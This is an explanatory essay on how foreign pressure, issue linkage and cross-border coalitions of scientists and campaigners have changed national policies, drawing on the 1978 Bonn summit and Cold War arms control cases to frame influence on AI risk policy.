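# How Foreign Governments, Scientists and Campaigns Influence Other Countries' Debates on AI Risk

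## What are reverberation and synergistic linkage?

Governments, scientists and campaigners often try to change other countries' policies. Many of their efforts on artificial intelligence (AI) concern the risks that people could use the most capable systems to do great harm, or that the systems could slip out of human control. Political scientists were studying such influence, over trade, money and arms, long before diplomats took up AI. Two of the mechanisms they describe are reverberation and synergistic linkage. Reverberation occurs when pressure or messages from abroad change the balance of opinion inside a country. Synergistic linkage occurs when an international deal ties different issues together, so that a domestic majority forms for a policy that had none, even though nobody has changed their mind about what they want.

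The American political scientist Robert Putnam introduced both terms in *Diplomacy and domestic politics* (1988). He built his account around one case, the economic summit that seven large industrial democracies held in Bonn in July 1978, and that case is still the easiest introduction to the theory.

### The Bonn summit

The Western economies were recovering slowly from the first oil shock, and their governments disagreed about who was holding the recovery back. The Carter administration, the weaker economies and the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, wanted West Germany and Japan to stimulate their economies to help the others grow. The Germans and the Japanese answered that careful managers should not have to bail out spendthrifts. They complained in turn that price controls kept American oil below the world price, that Americans imported a great deal of oil, and that Washington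 seemed not to mind the falling dollar.

At Bonn each side gave the other what it had been asking for. The promises appear in The World and Japan Database's *Declaration, Bonn Summit* (1978). Germany would propose to its legislature, by the end of August, extra measures worth up to 1% of national product. Japan would aim for growth about 1.5 percentage points above the previous year's. The United States would raise the price of its oil to the world level by the end of 1980 and save about 2.5 million barrels of imported oil a day by 1985. France and Britain went along with the Tokyo Round, the trade negotiations then under way.

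The U.S. State Department's *Minutes of the Bonn Economic Summit Meeting* show that the leaders considered audiences at home when settling these figures. The Japanese prime minister, Takeo Fukuda, had a growth target of 7% and was happy for the others to quote him on it, but he did not want it in the text. He said Japan would be the only country with a growth target and expected criticism for that. President Carter suggested stating the increase from the previous year instead. Fukuda pointed out that people would add 1.5 points to the previous year's figure of about 5.5%, but he accepted the wording.

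According to Putnam, a strong minority in each of the three governments already favoured, on domestic grounds, the policies that foreigners were demanding. In Germany this minority included officials in the Chancellor's Office and the Economics Ministry, along with people in the Social Democratic party and the trade unions. They thought a stimulus desirable in itself, especially with an election due in 1980. The Finance Ministry, the Free Democrats (the junior party in the coalition), the banks and the leadership of the central bank opposed it. Chancellor Helmut Schmidt acted reluctant in public, and only his closest advisers knew that he "let himself be pushed" into something he privately wanted. The minutes of the last session, held behind closed doors, support this account only weakly. Schmidt said there that he had been willing to name a figure of up to 1%, and that the American delegation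 had asked for its removal, but the bargain was largely made by then.

In Japan the expansionists were business interests, the trade ministry, the Economic Planning Agency and some ruling-party politicians. They used American pressure as one of their main arguments against the Ministry of Finance, which resisted them. An unhappy insider at that ministry attributed the result 70% to foreign pressure and 30% to internal politics; an official at the trade ministry guessed fifty-fifty. In Washington, senior economic officials wanted higher oil prices, while the president's political aides and a blocking group in Congress did not. American negotiators occasionally invited their foreign counterparts to press the United States harder. In his closing remarks, as published by the American Presidency Project, Carter said that the United States had made its energy commitments partly at the request of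 others, and also that oil was too cheap in his own country.

None of these minorities could win alone, because each faced opponents who could stop it. Putnam concludes that foreign pressure was necessary for the changes but would not have been enough without supporters inside each government. He grants that it is hard to establish what would have happened without the foreign pressure.

*Macroeconomic Policy* (Fischer, Blumenthal and colleagues, 1988) includes recollections from people who took part. Charles Schultze, who had been Carter's chief economic adviser, recalled that officials from the Treasury and other agencies cited the Bonn commitment in every meeting during the fight over oil prices in early 1979, and that it was decisive. Michael Blumenthal, the Treasury secretary at the time, thought the governments had wanted to do most of what their leaders agreed at the summit anyway,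 and that it was unrealistic to see summits as true bargaining. But he also thought summits helped leaders bring their constituencies along, and Schmidt similarly said that participants sometimes used one another to overcome opposition at home. These recollections came nine years later. Schultze's is the strongest evidence because it concerns particular meetings about a particular decision. On Germany, however, he relied on research that Putnam had co-written, so his agreement with Putnam there adds little independent support.

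Governments kept nearly all their promises, though the United States was late. In April 1979 Carter decided to end oil price controls gradually, and prices reached the world level only in October 1981. His political aides had won a delay until after the 1980 election.

### Two tables, ratification and the win-set

Putnam describes diplomacy of this kind as a two-level game, in which a national leader plays at two tables at once. Foreign leaders sit at the international table (Level I), while parties, ministries, legislators, interest groups and the leader's own advisers sit at the domestic table (Level II). A move that makes sense at one table may be foolish at the other. Higher oil prices, for example, were a sensible concession to offer Schmidt but politically dangerous with American voters. The leader cannot play the two games separately for long, because people at both tables will eventually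 see whether oil prices rise.

Ratification links the tables. Putnam uses the word for any domestic process, formal or informal, that must endorse an agreement or put it into effect. Examples include a two-thirds vote of the US Senate on a treaty and the decision of trade unions in an indebted country on whether to cooperate with an austerity programme their government has negotiated with the International Monetary Fund (IMF). The process need not be democratic; in 1930 Japan's military had a special role in ratifying a naval treaty. By this definition, a one-party state also has a Level II, made up of the ministries, commanders or party bodies that can refuse to carry out a deal. At Bonn the leaders ended their declaration by promising to seek parliamentary and public support, but for American oil prices the ratification that mattered was an argument among Carter's own officials.

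Voters at Level II can only accept or reject an agreement, because any amendment needs the other countries' approval and reopens the talks. They therefore compare the agreement with having no agreement, rather than with the one they would have liked best. A country's win-set is the set of all agreements its voters would accept on this basis, and a deal is possible only where the win-sets of all the parties overlap.

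A large win-set makes agreement easier but weakens a negotiator's bargaining position. Suppose two countries are dividing 100 units of some benefit, and each could ratify any deal that gave it at least 30. Every split between 30–70 and 70–30 is then possible. If the second country's legislature now insists on at least 60, the first can get no more than 40, so the constraint helps the second country. But if the legislature insists on 75, there is no deal that both sides could ratify. American negotiators used this kind of constraint in the Panama Canal talks, when they reminded the Panamanians that any treaty would need the votes of 67 senators.

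A leader with a small win-set also risks making a promise in good faith and then failing to deliver. Putnam calls this involuntary defection, to distinguish it from cheating. The other governments at Bonn worried that Carter would do this. Carter sent Senator Robert Byrd to Germany before the summit and then explained his own political problems to Schmidt in person, to convince him that ending oil price controls at once was impossible but ending them by 1981 was feasible.

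Putnam uses a small voting example to show that a divided country can be easier to deal with than a united one. Suppose there are two possible agreements, A and B, and a simple majority decides. In the divided country, 45% of voters rank A first, no agreement second and B last. Another 45% rank B first, no agreement second and A last. The remaining 10% rank B first, A second and no agreement last. In the united country, 90% rank A first, no agreement second and B last, while the other 10% rank B first, A second and no agreement last.

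| Vote | Divided country | United country |
|---|---|---|
| A against no agreement | 55 to 45, A passes | 100 to 0, A passes |
| B against no agreement | 55 to 45, B passes | 10 to 90, B fails |
| A against B, if the choice were purely domestic | 45 to 55, B wins | 90 to 10, A wins |

The divided country can ratify either agreement, while the united one can ratify only A. A foreign government that could accept only B would therefore get a deal with the divided country but not with the united one. If the foreign government could accept only A, the divided country could still ratify A, even though B would have won there if the matter had been purely domestic. Putnam argues that, in this sense, an internally divided government is more likely to strike a deal than one firmly committed to a single policy.

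The result depends on the 10% who prefer either agreement to none, and on the voting rule. If that 10% ranked no agreement first, A and B would each get 45% and fail. If ratification required two-thirds, as it does for treaties in the US Senate, 55% would not be enough, so the divided country could ratify neither agreement, while the united country could still ratify A.

The kind of domestic division also matters. In the example, people disagree about which agreement is good, which Putnam calls a heterogeneous conflict. In a homogeneous conflict, everyone at home wants roughly the same thing and they differ only on how much to risk for it, as hawks and doves do over arms control. Foreigners then find few allies inside the other country, and internal division makes a deal harder. Putnam suspects that the common view of domestic politics as an obstacle to cooperation comes from homogeneous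 conflicts.

### Reverberation

So far we have treated voters' rankings as fixed, but governments also try to change them. Ambassadors court opinion leaders and opposition parties, and Japanese officials visit members of Congress, hoping to enlarge the set of agreements that the other country would accept. Sometimes foreign pressure shifts the domestic balance unintentionally. Putnam calls both effects reverberation. Dieter Hiss, who prepared the Bonn summit for Schmidt and favoured a stimulus himself, later wrote that summits change national policy only insofar as they change public opinion and the attitudes of political groups. He thought a small shift was often enough, because it can turn a strong but blocked minority into a bare majority.

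Putnam offers two reasons why self-interested people might care what foreigners want. The first is that offending foreigners can harm them in the long run, so it can be prudent to go along even with a policy they dislike. This reason should matter more in countries that depend heavily on others and, within a country, to those with more at stake abroad, such as multinational companies and international banks.

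The second reason is persuasion. On many international questions nobody is sure what the right policy is, so a message from abroad may carry information, or at least authority. It can change some minds, win over the undecided and encourage people who had thought themselves alone. One German who came to support stimulus late and reluctantly explained that even the Bank for International Settlements, a cautious organisation of central bankers in Basel, had supported it in the end. The source mattered as much as the argument, because support from central bankers was harder to dismiss than support from a country that wanted to sell Germany more goods. Another German, who had been enthusiastic from the start, welcomed the outside pressure as a "tailwind", which strengthened his position in the debate without changing his opinion.

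A foreign endorsement may change policy by persuading only a few undecided legislators. In a hypothetical legislature of 100 members, 40 are firmly for a measure, 45 are firmly against and 15 are undecided. Without outside influence, five of the undecided would vote for it and ten against, and it would fail by 45 to 55. If a respected foreign body endorses the measure and six of those ten change their minds, it passes by 51 to 49, even though no firm opponent has changed sides and the shift would barely show in an opinion poll. But if the same endorsement annoyed just two supporters into voting no, the measure would fail by 49 to 51.

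That last case is a mild form of negative reverberation, in which foreign pressure turns domestic opinion against what the foreigners want. Putnam expects this mainly when the audience sees the source as an adversary. He draws on cognitive balance theory, which holds that people try to keep their attitudes consistent, so someone who distrusts a foreign government will be inclined to distrust the policy it recommends. He expects persuasion to work best between countries with close relations, and thinks it is probably more common in economic negotiations than in political and military ones. If he is right, messages about AI should be more persuasive between Brussels and Washington than between Washington and Beijing, which are rivals and treat the technology partly as a matter of security.

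Putnam also thinks negative reverberation is probably less common than the positive kind, because foreigners who expect a backlash tend to keep quiet. The public record will therefore contain few backlashes even if pressure would often have caused one, so their rarity does not show that pressure is safe. Putnam admits that the effect of foreign pressure in a particular case is hard to predict, and he did not test these expectations. Later researchers have done so with experiments on how people respond to foreign messages.

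His evidence for positive reverberation is mostly testimony, and the weakness of such testimony is that politicians quote foreigners when it suits them. After Schmidt cited a summit statement to a domestic audience, one of his aides privately called the argument "not intellectually valid, but politically useful". Someone who saw only the speech could not tell whether the foreign statement had persuaded anybody or had only been used to justify a decision already made.

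Talks between Italy and the IMF in 1977 raise the same difficulty. The IMF's negotiator met the unions and left-wing parties, who opposed the austerity he was asking for, and recast his proposal around long-term investment and recovery without dropping the short-term demands. The Communists came to support the proposal, until a quarrel inside the party ended their support. This looks like deliberate reverberation, but Putnam also notes the economist Luigi Spaventa's reading that the unions and the Communists had favoured austerity all along and found the foreign demands useful in dealing with their own members.

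Officials' reports to other governments also need careful reading. A U.S. State Department document on the follow-up to the 1977 summit records that German and Japanese representatives said their summit commitments had played a role in their governments' expansionary decisions that September. They may well have been right, but they were also explaining themselves to partners they had disappointed. Germany had missed its growth target, and Japan had not reduced its trade surplus.

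### Synergistic linkage

The other mechanism, which Putnam calls synergistic linkage, requires no persuasion. It ties issues together in international negotiations in a way that changes which outcomes are feasible domestically. Suppose that most legislators oppose ending oil price controls, but some of them would accept it in return for more jobs in export industries. Nobody can offer them that trade through domestic policy alone, because the jobs depend on faster growth in Germany and Japan, which no American law can bring about. A president can offer it by securing faster growth abroad in exchange for higher oil prices at home.

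In a hypothetical legislature of 100 members, 40 want to end oil price controls and 60 do not. Fifteen of the 60 represent districts that depend on exports. Their first choice is a package of higher oil prices and more export jobs, their second is no change, and their last is higher oil prices alone. A vote on ending the controls alone fails 40 to 60, but a vote on the package passes 55 to 45 if the original 40 still support it.

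The summit did not change how the fifteen rank the options, but it put their first choice on the ballot. In the reverberation example, the ballot stayed the same and six members came to rank its two options differently. Reverberation therefore changes what people think, while linkage changes what they can choose. If Germany and Japan withdrew their side of the bargain, the fifteen would go back to voting no, but a legislator persuaded by a foreign endorsement would have no such reason to turn back.

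A concession from abroad should therefore go to the people whose votes it can change, which matters much more than its total value to the receiving country. A tariff cut on a product that interests a committed free-trader gains no new vote, so a smaller cut that wins over someone undecided does more for ratification. Putnam expects chances for linkage to multiply as economies become more dependent on one another, because other countries then control more of what voters want.

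Putnam names both mechanisms as causes of the Bonn agreement, but it is hard to say how much each contributed. The linkage offered little material gain. Schultze, in Fischer and colleagues, quotes a memorandum that the president's economic advisers wrote just before the summit, estimating that American exports would grow by about $2 billion a year faster if the industrial countries raised their growth by an average of one percentage point. A 1 or 2 percent fall in the dollar would have had the same effect on the trade balance. Schultze thought this hardly earthshaking, and said that after months of bargaining, success had come to matter more as a symbol.

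The order of events supports the same conclusion. The Germans and the Japanese had irrevocably enacted their parts of the deal more than six months before Carter acted on oil, so the United States could have broken its promise and still kept the benefit. Yet Putnam found that almost nobody on either side of the argument in Washington treated the Bonn pledge as irrelevant. He attributes this to the political and diplomatic damage that breaking it would have caused. That explanation is much closer to his first reason for reverberation, the consequences of offending foreigners, than to linkage. Linkage may have made the promise possible, and reverberation may then have protected it until the president kept it.

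A bargain of this sort can also make the next one less likely. A second oil shock and higher inflation followed the summit, and many people came to see the deal as a mistake. Fischer and colleagues report that in 1986 German policymakers cited the Bonn deal when arguing against a new one, in which Germany would have expanded its budget while the United States cut its own.

### Why preferences are not fixed in advance

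Putnam argues that negotiations between states can change each country's position through reverberation and synergistic linkage. Scholars of domestic politics therefore can't work out what a country wants from its parties, interest groups and institutions, then hand the result to scholars of international relations as a fixed starting point for the bargaining. In reverberation, the talks change what people at home prefer. In synergistic linkage, people's preferences stay the same, but the talks add a new option, which can change the country's position because that position depends on both the preferences and the options available.

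He also doubts that a country has a single position to begin with. In 1978, "the" German view on stimulus would have depended on whether one asked the Chancellor's Office or the Finance Ministry. He proposes treating "the state" as a plural noun. The official line before a negotiation is therefore a poor guide to its outcome. It helps more to know how large the losing side is, what its opponents would accept in exchange, and whose word those opponents respect.

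The leader's own preferences matter too. Putnam first assumes a negotiator with no views of his own, but later drops the assumption because leaders often use talks to get what they privately want, as Schmidt did. Leaders can also refuse a deal their country would accept. In 1919 perhaps 80% of the American public and of the Senate favoured the Versailles Treaty with certain reservations, which Britain and France could have accepted, but President Wilson would not consent to them.

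In this model, the leader is the only formal link between the two tables. Domestic groups in one country influence those in another through their governments, or through messages that happen to reach the other country. Putnam acknowledges that this is a considerable simplification, because groups at different domestic tables also deal with one another directly. He writes that leaving out these "cross-table" alliances is more misleading the less politically visible an issue is and the more often the governments negotiate. Farmers' representatives in the European Community had many direct ties with their counterparts in other member states. A mining company might advise both its home government and the government whose minerals it wanted, and so sit at two domestic tables in the same negotiation. Putnam left the strategic consequences of such contacts for later work, and theorists of transnational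 coalitions have since studied them.

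## How have cross-border coalitions changed national policy before?

Putnam left direct contacts between groups in different countries for later work, but these contacts can be extensive. During the Cold War, American physicists argued about missile defence with Soviet academicians, West German Social Democrats held regular talks with the ruling parties of Eastern Europe, and an American environmental group signed an agreement with the Soviet Academy of Sciences. In the 1990s several political scientists built theories around contacts like these. Nuclear arms control is a good test of these theories because scientists tried to change a rival power's policy on a dangerous technology.

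### Ways around the negotiators

Jeffrey Knopf (1993), in *Beyond two-level games*, objected that Putnam had not distinguished clearly enough between three kinds of contact. In a transgovernmental contact, officials of one government work with officials of another, as American negotiators did before Bonn when they asked their foreign counterparts to press Washington harder. A transnational contact links private groups in different countries, such as two peace movements. In a cross-level contact, people outside government in one country influence the government of another. Knopf also adds bargaining among allies as a further level, because a government negotiating with an adversary must also keep its allies content.

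Knopf applied the scheme to the American–Soviet talks of the 1980s on intermediate-range nuclear forces (INF), land-based missiles that could cross Europe but not the Atlantic. The Reagan administration proposed a "zero option", under which it would cancel its new missiles in Western Europe if the Soviet Union scrapped the ones it already had. Knopf argues that European protests pushed Washington towards this offer by worrying European governments, which then pressed the Americans, and by strengthening certain officials in the administration's internal debates. He interviewed 23 American officials about arms control, and 17 brought up INF or European pressure before he asked, so officials were certainly aware of the pressure. Its effect is less clear, because a hard-liner could support the zero option expecting Moscow to refuse it, and the protesters themselves wanted more. E. P. Thompson,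 a founder of the anti-nuclear campaign, answered the offer with "yes, but MORE".

*Double-Edged Diplomacy* (Evans, Jacobson and Putnam, 1993) collects eleven case studies of two-level bargaining, in which leaders negotiate with foreign governments and domestic constituencies at the same time. The cases range from nuclear disarmament to human rights and trade, and they generally show that an international bargain can collapse when the leaders who strike it ignore constituencies at home. The book concentrates on what leaders can do in these negotiations. Knopf points out that its introduction lists five strategies for a head of government and none for a group that seeks allies abroad on its own initiative. Its conclusion discusses when transnational alliances made a difference, but rules them out on security issues. Knopf thinks the INF talks show that this is a mistake. If he is wrong, campaigners'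 foreign contacts should have little influence on AI policy wherever governments treat AI as a security issue.

In *Activists Beyond Borders* (1998), Margaret Keck and Kathryn Sikkink described a strategy for groups whose own government will not listen to them. Such a group sends information to allies abroad, who persuade their own governments or an international organisation to put pressure on the group's government. Keck and Sikkink call this the boomerang, because the demand leaves the country and comes back with more force. They drew it partly from human rights campaigns in Latin America, where relatives of people seized by the military got no help from the courts at home but could reach Amnesty International and, in time, the US Congress. The boomerang makes foreign influence harder to measure, because a demand that looks foreign may have started inside the country, and foreign allies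 may only have added pressure.

Foreigners can also influence policy without pressuring anyone. In *Introduction*, the opening essay of a journal issue on experts and international policy, Peter Haas (1992) describes governments that do not know where their interests lie because they do not understand the problem. They may not know, for example, how to avoid nuclear destruction or what to do about a possible threat to the ozone layer. Raw data will not help them much, so they turn to specialists to explain how the process works and what would happen if they acted on it.

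Haas calls a network of specialists an epistemic community if its members have recognised expertise and share values that give them a reason to act, beliefs about what causes the problem, standards for judging evidence, and a set of practices for dealing with it. Scientists who agreed that a technology was dangerous but disagreed about why would not qualify. Members of an epistemic community can advise officials in several countries on what their countries' interests are, and those countries' policies may then converge. If members also take posts in ministries and international secretariats, their influence can last.

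Haas accepts that the distribution of power limits the influence of expert communities. In the same journal issue, G. John Ikenberry studied the economists who planned the post-war economic order and found that experts could agree only on questions at some distance from political conflict. The contributors checked for influence in a sensible way, by comparing policymakers in one country over time and comparing countries that had an active expert community with countries that did not.

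### Why the same idea succeeds in one capital and fails in another

Such comparisons show that the same idea can achieve much more in one country than in another. Thomas Risse offers an explanation in a 1994 essay reprinted in *Domestic Politics and Norm Diffusion in International Relations*. People who carry an idea across a border need access to the other country's political system, and then partners who can build a winning coalition there. Risse argues that both depend on the country's domestic structure, by which he means its political institutions, the links between state and society, and the values that nearly everyone there takes for granted.

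His main example is "common security", the principle that in the nuclear age neither side in the East–West conflict could be safe unless both felt safe. European peace researchers and Social Democrats developed it in the late 1970s, along with proposals for "nonoffensive defence", which meant arranging armies so that they could repel an invasion but not launch one. The same loose network of scholars, scientists and politicians promoted these ideas in Moscow, Washington and Bonn, so the message was roughly the same in three different political systems.

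The Soviet Union was so centralised that outsiders had few ways to influence policy, and only the top leadership mattered. Exchanges between Western experts and Soviet institutes had almost no effect on foreign policy before Mikhail Gorbachev came to power in 1985, but had a large and quick effect afterwards. In the United States the network easily found sympathetic members of Congress, but power was so dispersed, and coalitions shifted so often, that it won only where public opinion or powerful legislators already favoured its position. West Germany lay between the two. Its parties, churches and trade unions were harder to gain access to than Congress, and they moved slowly because the system was built for compromise, but any consensus they reached tended to last. The Social Democrats adopted a version of the idea in 1979, opinion polls showed strong support by about 1982–83, and the governing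 Christian Democrats were using similar language by the mid-1980s.

Risse estimates that the idea of common security took less than four years from first exposure to affect policy in Moscow, and about ten years in Bonn. It never became a mainstream position in Washington. By early 1989, the German public had been enthusiastic about Gorbachev for more than two years, but the new Bush administration responded to him with a policy called "status quo plus".

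The Soviet part of the argument depends on personal contacts between Soviet experts and Westerners. In September 1980 the former Swedish prime minister Olof Palme founded an international commission on disarmament. Egon Bahr, a German Social Democrat, introduced the idea of common security into its discussions. The Soviet member was Georgii Arbatov, who ran the Moscow institute that studied the United States and Canada. The commission published its report in 1982, and after 1985 Arbatov was one of Gorbachev's closest foreign policy advisers. In February 1986 Gorbachev told a Communist Party congress that security between the two superpowers could only be mutual, in language that closely resembled the report's. The idea of nonoffensive defence spread in a similar way. Arbatov's deputy, Andrei Kokoshin, attended an East–West working group on conventional forces from 1984, and later argued for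 a defensive army in articles written with a Soviet general. In December 1988 Gorbachev announced large troop cuts without asking for any in return.

The people involved have confirmed much of this. Gorbachev said that his views were "close or identical" to those of the European Social Democrats, and he named the Palme commission's report in an exchange with Willy Brandt, the former German chancellor. Arbatov wrote that the commission had introduced common security to Soviet officials. Eduard Shevardnadze, Gorbachev's foreign minister, also referred to Palme's importance, according to notes of an interview with the political scientist Matthew Evangelista (Russian Peace and Democracy, *Matthew Evangelista, 1994*). But Gorbachev was courting the Social Democrats when he praised them, and Arbatov had sat on the commission himself. Risse concedes that Gorbachev's remarks may have been self-serving,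 but answers that Gorbachev had few settled views on foreign policy before he took office and then acted on the ones he adopted.

The change in Soviet policy has three obvious rival explanations: the declining Soviet economy could not carry the military burden, Reagan's arms build-up left Moscow no choice, or a new leader wanted something new. Risse argues that economic hardship was compatible with several policies. China's leaders, under roughly similar domestic conditions, reformed the economy but kept the repressive state intact. He replies to the argument from military pressure that Gorbachev's immediate predecessors, Yuri Andropov and Konstantin Chernenko, faced the same build-up and an equally poor economy, yet walked out of arms talks and sped up the deployment of new missiles. Some Soviet reformers also said that the build-up had made their work harder.

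The change of leader is a more serious rival explanation. The Soviet Union was about as centralised in 1980 as in 1986, so its structure cannot explain why the idea failed under Brezhnev and succeeded under Gorbachev. Risse accepts that a reform-minded leader had to come first. The foreigners can claim a share in the content of the new policy, because they gave definite form to a change that Gorbachev was already inclined to make. Risse also counts political culture as part of "structure", which is a little too convenient, since one can nearly always say afterwards that a failed idea did not suit the culture.

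With those reservations, the argument leads to some predictions about AI. China's political system is the closest to the Soviet one, so foreign scientists should find few ways to reach policymakers. Meetings with Chinese experts should change little unless those experts advise the top leadership and the leadership already leans towards the idea. If both conditions hold, policy could change within a few years without any public campaign, though the theory gives no basis for predicting the direction of the change. In Washington, foreigners should easily get meetings, hearings and draft bills, but they should win few lasting laws unless they find partners on several sides of American politics.

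The European Union is harder to classify because Risse did not write about it, and the closest of his types, West Germany, is an imperfect match. The European Parliament and the member governments must agree on laws that the European Commission proposes, so ideas from abroad should enter slowly, change considerably in negotiation, and persist once they become law. But the strong national parties that spread the idea of common security in West Germany have only loose counterparts at the European level, so this is the least certain of the predictions.

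### The Pugwash meetings and missile defence

An older case concerns the idea that limiting defences against nuclear missiles can slow the race in offensive weapons. Many people found this perverse when they first heard it, because a defence seems harmless if it only protects people. But a government that expects the other side's defence to stop its missiles will build more of them so that enough get through, and the other side will then enlarge its defence.

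Emanuel Adler's *The emergence of cooperation* (1992) argues that an epistemic community of American specialists played a key part in creating the shared international understanding of nuclear arms control. The specialists had worked out their ideas by the early 1960s. Nobody had fought a war in which both sides used nuclear weapons, so leaders could not learn from experience and had to rely on the specialists' abstract models.

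The Pugwash conferences had brought together scientists from East and West in a private capacity since 1957. At the conference in India in early 1964, the Americans Jack Ruina and Murray Gell-Mann presented a paper on the dangers of missile defence. Soviet participants were sceptical, and so was their government. When the US defence secretary, Robert McNamara, urged limits on missile defence at a summit in New Jersey in June 1967, Premier Alexei Kosygin defended such systems as a way of saving lives. Yet in 1972 the two countries concluded the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which strictly limited both sides' defences.

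The proposed chain of influence runs from American specialists to Soviet scientists, through Pugwash and similar meetings, and from those scientists to the Soviet leadership. The last link is the hardest to document. Evangelista used Russian archives and interviews to study Soviet policy on missile defence, nuclear testing and conventional forces. In *Unarmed Forces* (1999), he concludes that transnational actors were at times crucial in moving Soviet policy towards moderation, because they brought information and ideas into a closed society. While still writing the book, he told Russian Peace and Democracy in an interview that the archives held less than one might hope. Many years later, in a review forum published by ISSF, a network of security scholars, he wrote that newer research by David Holloway and others gives a much richer account of the Soviet side than he had been able to give.

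Cost and the military balance explain much of the Soviet decision to sign the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. Missile defence was expensive, and an attacker could overwhelm it by adding warheads, which cost less. By the end of the 1960s the Soviet Union had nearly caught up in long-range missiles and had reason to fear a contest in defensive technology, where the Americans were ahead. McNamara had also made the argument against missile defence to Kosygin in official talks, so it did not reach Moscow only through Pugwash. A change of leader explains less, because Brezhnev and Kosygin were in office both when Moscow defended missile defence and when it signed the treaty. Soviet leaders had enough reasons of their own to want some limit, and the scientists' most likely contribution was to make a limit on defence in particular seem reasonable.

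The issue returned in March 1983, when Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a plan for missile defences in space. *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War nuclear arms race* (von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran, 2026) is a history of what followed, written by three physicists who took part. The head of one Soviet missile enterprise had already proposed placing interceptors in orbit. Evgeny Velikhov, a vice-president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, took part in official reviews that exposed the weaknesses of such schemes. Roald Sagdeev, who directed the Academy's Space Research Institute, then led studies recommending that the government develop much cheaper countermeasures rather than copy SDI.

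Both men had benefited from years of discussions with senior American physicists. But Velikhov had developed high-powered lasers himself and hardly needed Americans to explain their limits. Soviet experts might well have given the same advice without those discussions, and the cost of a Soviet SDI was another reason for it.

In the United States, the ABM Treaty survived SDI because its defenders found strong partners. Risse describes a coalition of arms control experts, European allies and members of Congress, above all Senator Sam Nunn, who became chairman of the Armed Services Committee. Risse says this was probably the American experts' most important success. In the case of the seismic stations, Nunn was on the other side.

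### Seismometers in Kazakhstan

The 1963 treaty banning nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water still allowed them underground, because the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on how to detect cheating. American opponents of a full ban claimed that the Soviets could muffle an explosion by a factor of 300 by setting it off in a huge cavern. The Soviet government feared the many inspections that the United States demanded on Soviet territory.

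One way to detect small nuclear tests was to listen at higher frequencies than seismologists normally use for earthquakes. Von Hippel and colleagues reproduce a Norwegian recording from 14 September 1979 that shows a distant earthquake between 1.2 and 3.2 hertz. At 3.2 to 5.2 hertz, a nuclear test in Kazakhstan stands out as a tall, narrow peak, although its yield was only half a kiloton, about a thirtieth of the Hiroshima bomb's. Instruments close to a test site could detect such tests even more easily.

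Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear tests on 6 August 1985 and invited the United States to do the same, but Reagan was not interested. That autumn, at a conference in Copenhagen, Velikhov proposed that scientists set up their own laboratory to detect explosions, without waiting for governments. Frank von Hippel, chair of the Federation of American Scientists, offered to look for Western groups to support it. Meanwhile, Thomas Cochran of the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, was developing a similar plan. At a workshop in Moscow in May 1986, he proposed that the NRDC and the Soviet Academy jointly run seismic stations around both countries' main test sites. Velikhov spent the weekend consulting colleagues and seeking his government's approval, then signed. American seismologists arrived in Kazakhstan with their equipment on 9 July and began setting up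 three stations around the Semipalatinsk test site.

The link between the American proposal and the Soviet decision to admit foreign instruments is unusually short and clear. Cochran presented the plan to Velikhov, an adviser to Gorbachev, and the government agreed within days. The evidence is the participants' own account, recalled forty years later, and the article gives two different years for the Moscow workshop. The order of events also limits how much credit the Americans can claim. Gorbachev had stopped testing nine months before the workshop, and Velikhov had proposed a version of the plan in Copenhagen before Cochran presented his. Gorbachev also had his own reason to accept monitors, since they would make his moratorium more credible abroad. But he could have extended the moratorium without them, and previous Soviet governments had resisted foreign inspection for decades.

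The stations were also meant to influence Washington. The NRDC could not get a test ban from its own government, so it used something like a boomerang, finding a partner abroad and bringing home a new argument. The partner gave the Americans access to a place from which they could show that a ban was verifiable, which weakened one of the administration's main objections, but it applied no pressure itself. In August 1986 the House of Representatives voted to halt American tests above one kiloton for as long as the Soviet Union did the same. According to Risse, the administration, Republicans in Congress and leading Democrats, including Nunn, then defeated the measure.

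Finding enough votes in the Senate took another six years. In October 1992 President George H. W. Bush signed a law that halted American tests and required the government to begin negotiations on a complete ban. Those talks produced the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996. The United States has not ratified it, and it is not in force, but since 1998 every nuclear-armed country except North Korea has complied with it. This fits Risse's picture of Washington rather well, since entry took a few months but a winning coalition took years. We can't give the stations much of the credit for the law, though, because by October 1992 the Soviet Union no longer existed, and there was no longer a case for testing new weapons against it.

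People still disagree about who ended the Cold War. According to the publisher's description of Evangelista's *Unarmed Forces*, many observers think the activists had negligible influence and give the Reagan administration sole credit. Abrams (2001), in a review of the book, treats the belief that Reagan's hard line was vital as part of a conservative mythology. The cases support neither extreme. In 1986 a proposal by foreign scientists changed what the Soviet government did about monitoring, and the change can be traced to specific people and a specific weekend, but the scientists did not create the Soviet Union's economic troubles or choose its leaders.

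### Five tests of influence

The arms control cases suggest five questions to ask of any claim that foreigners changed a country's policy on AI.

1. *Did the idea arrive from abroad first?* Common security did, as far as the Soviet debate was concerned. Test-site monitoring is less clear, because Velikhov and the Americans arrived at it separately. In a boomerang the idea starts at home, and the question becomes whether it had any force before it left.
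2. *Did it reach people with power?* Soviet experts heard Western arguments for years under Brezhnev, with almost no effect on policy. A list of meetings is therefore weak evidence unless someone who attended them had the ear of a decision-maker.
3. *Did those people cite or use it?* Gorbachev's speech of 1986 echoed the Palme report. A public quotation may be only for show, so use in a private document, or in the wording of a rule, is worth more than a compliment in a speech.
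4. *Did policy change afterwards?* The House vote of 1986 shows the idea in use inside Congress, and testing went on. A change also has to be more than verbal. Gorbachev's troop cuts cost him something, and that makes them better evidence than his speeches.
5. *Would domestic causes have sufficed?* This is the hardest question, and the ABM Treaty shows why. Cost and the military balance might have led Moscow to sign without a single Pugwash meeting. It helps to ask about particular features of the policy as well as the policy as a whole, since domestic pressure may explain why a government acted but not why it chose that form of action.

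Political scientists use process tracing to judge whether a coalition changed policy, since they can't rerun the 1980s without the Palme commission. They set out each step by which the coalition is claimed to have influenced policy, work out what evidence that step should have left, and look for it. How strongly a piece of evidence supports the claim depends on how much more likely it would be if the claim were true than if it were false.

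Political scientists use the term "hoop test" for a condition that must be met if a claim is true. For example, if the Palme report shaped Gorbachev's speech of February 1986, someone close to him must have known of the report before then. The claim passes this test because his adviser Arbatov had helped to produce the report. Passing does not prove much, however, because advisers read many reports that change nothing.

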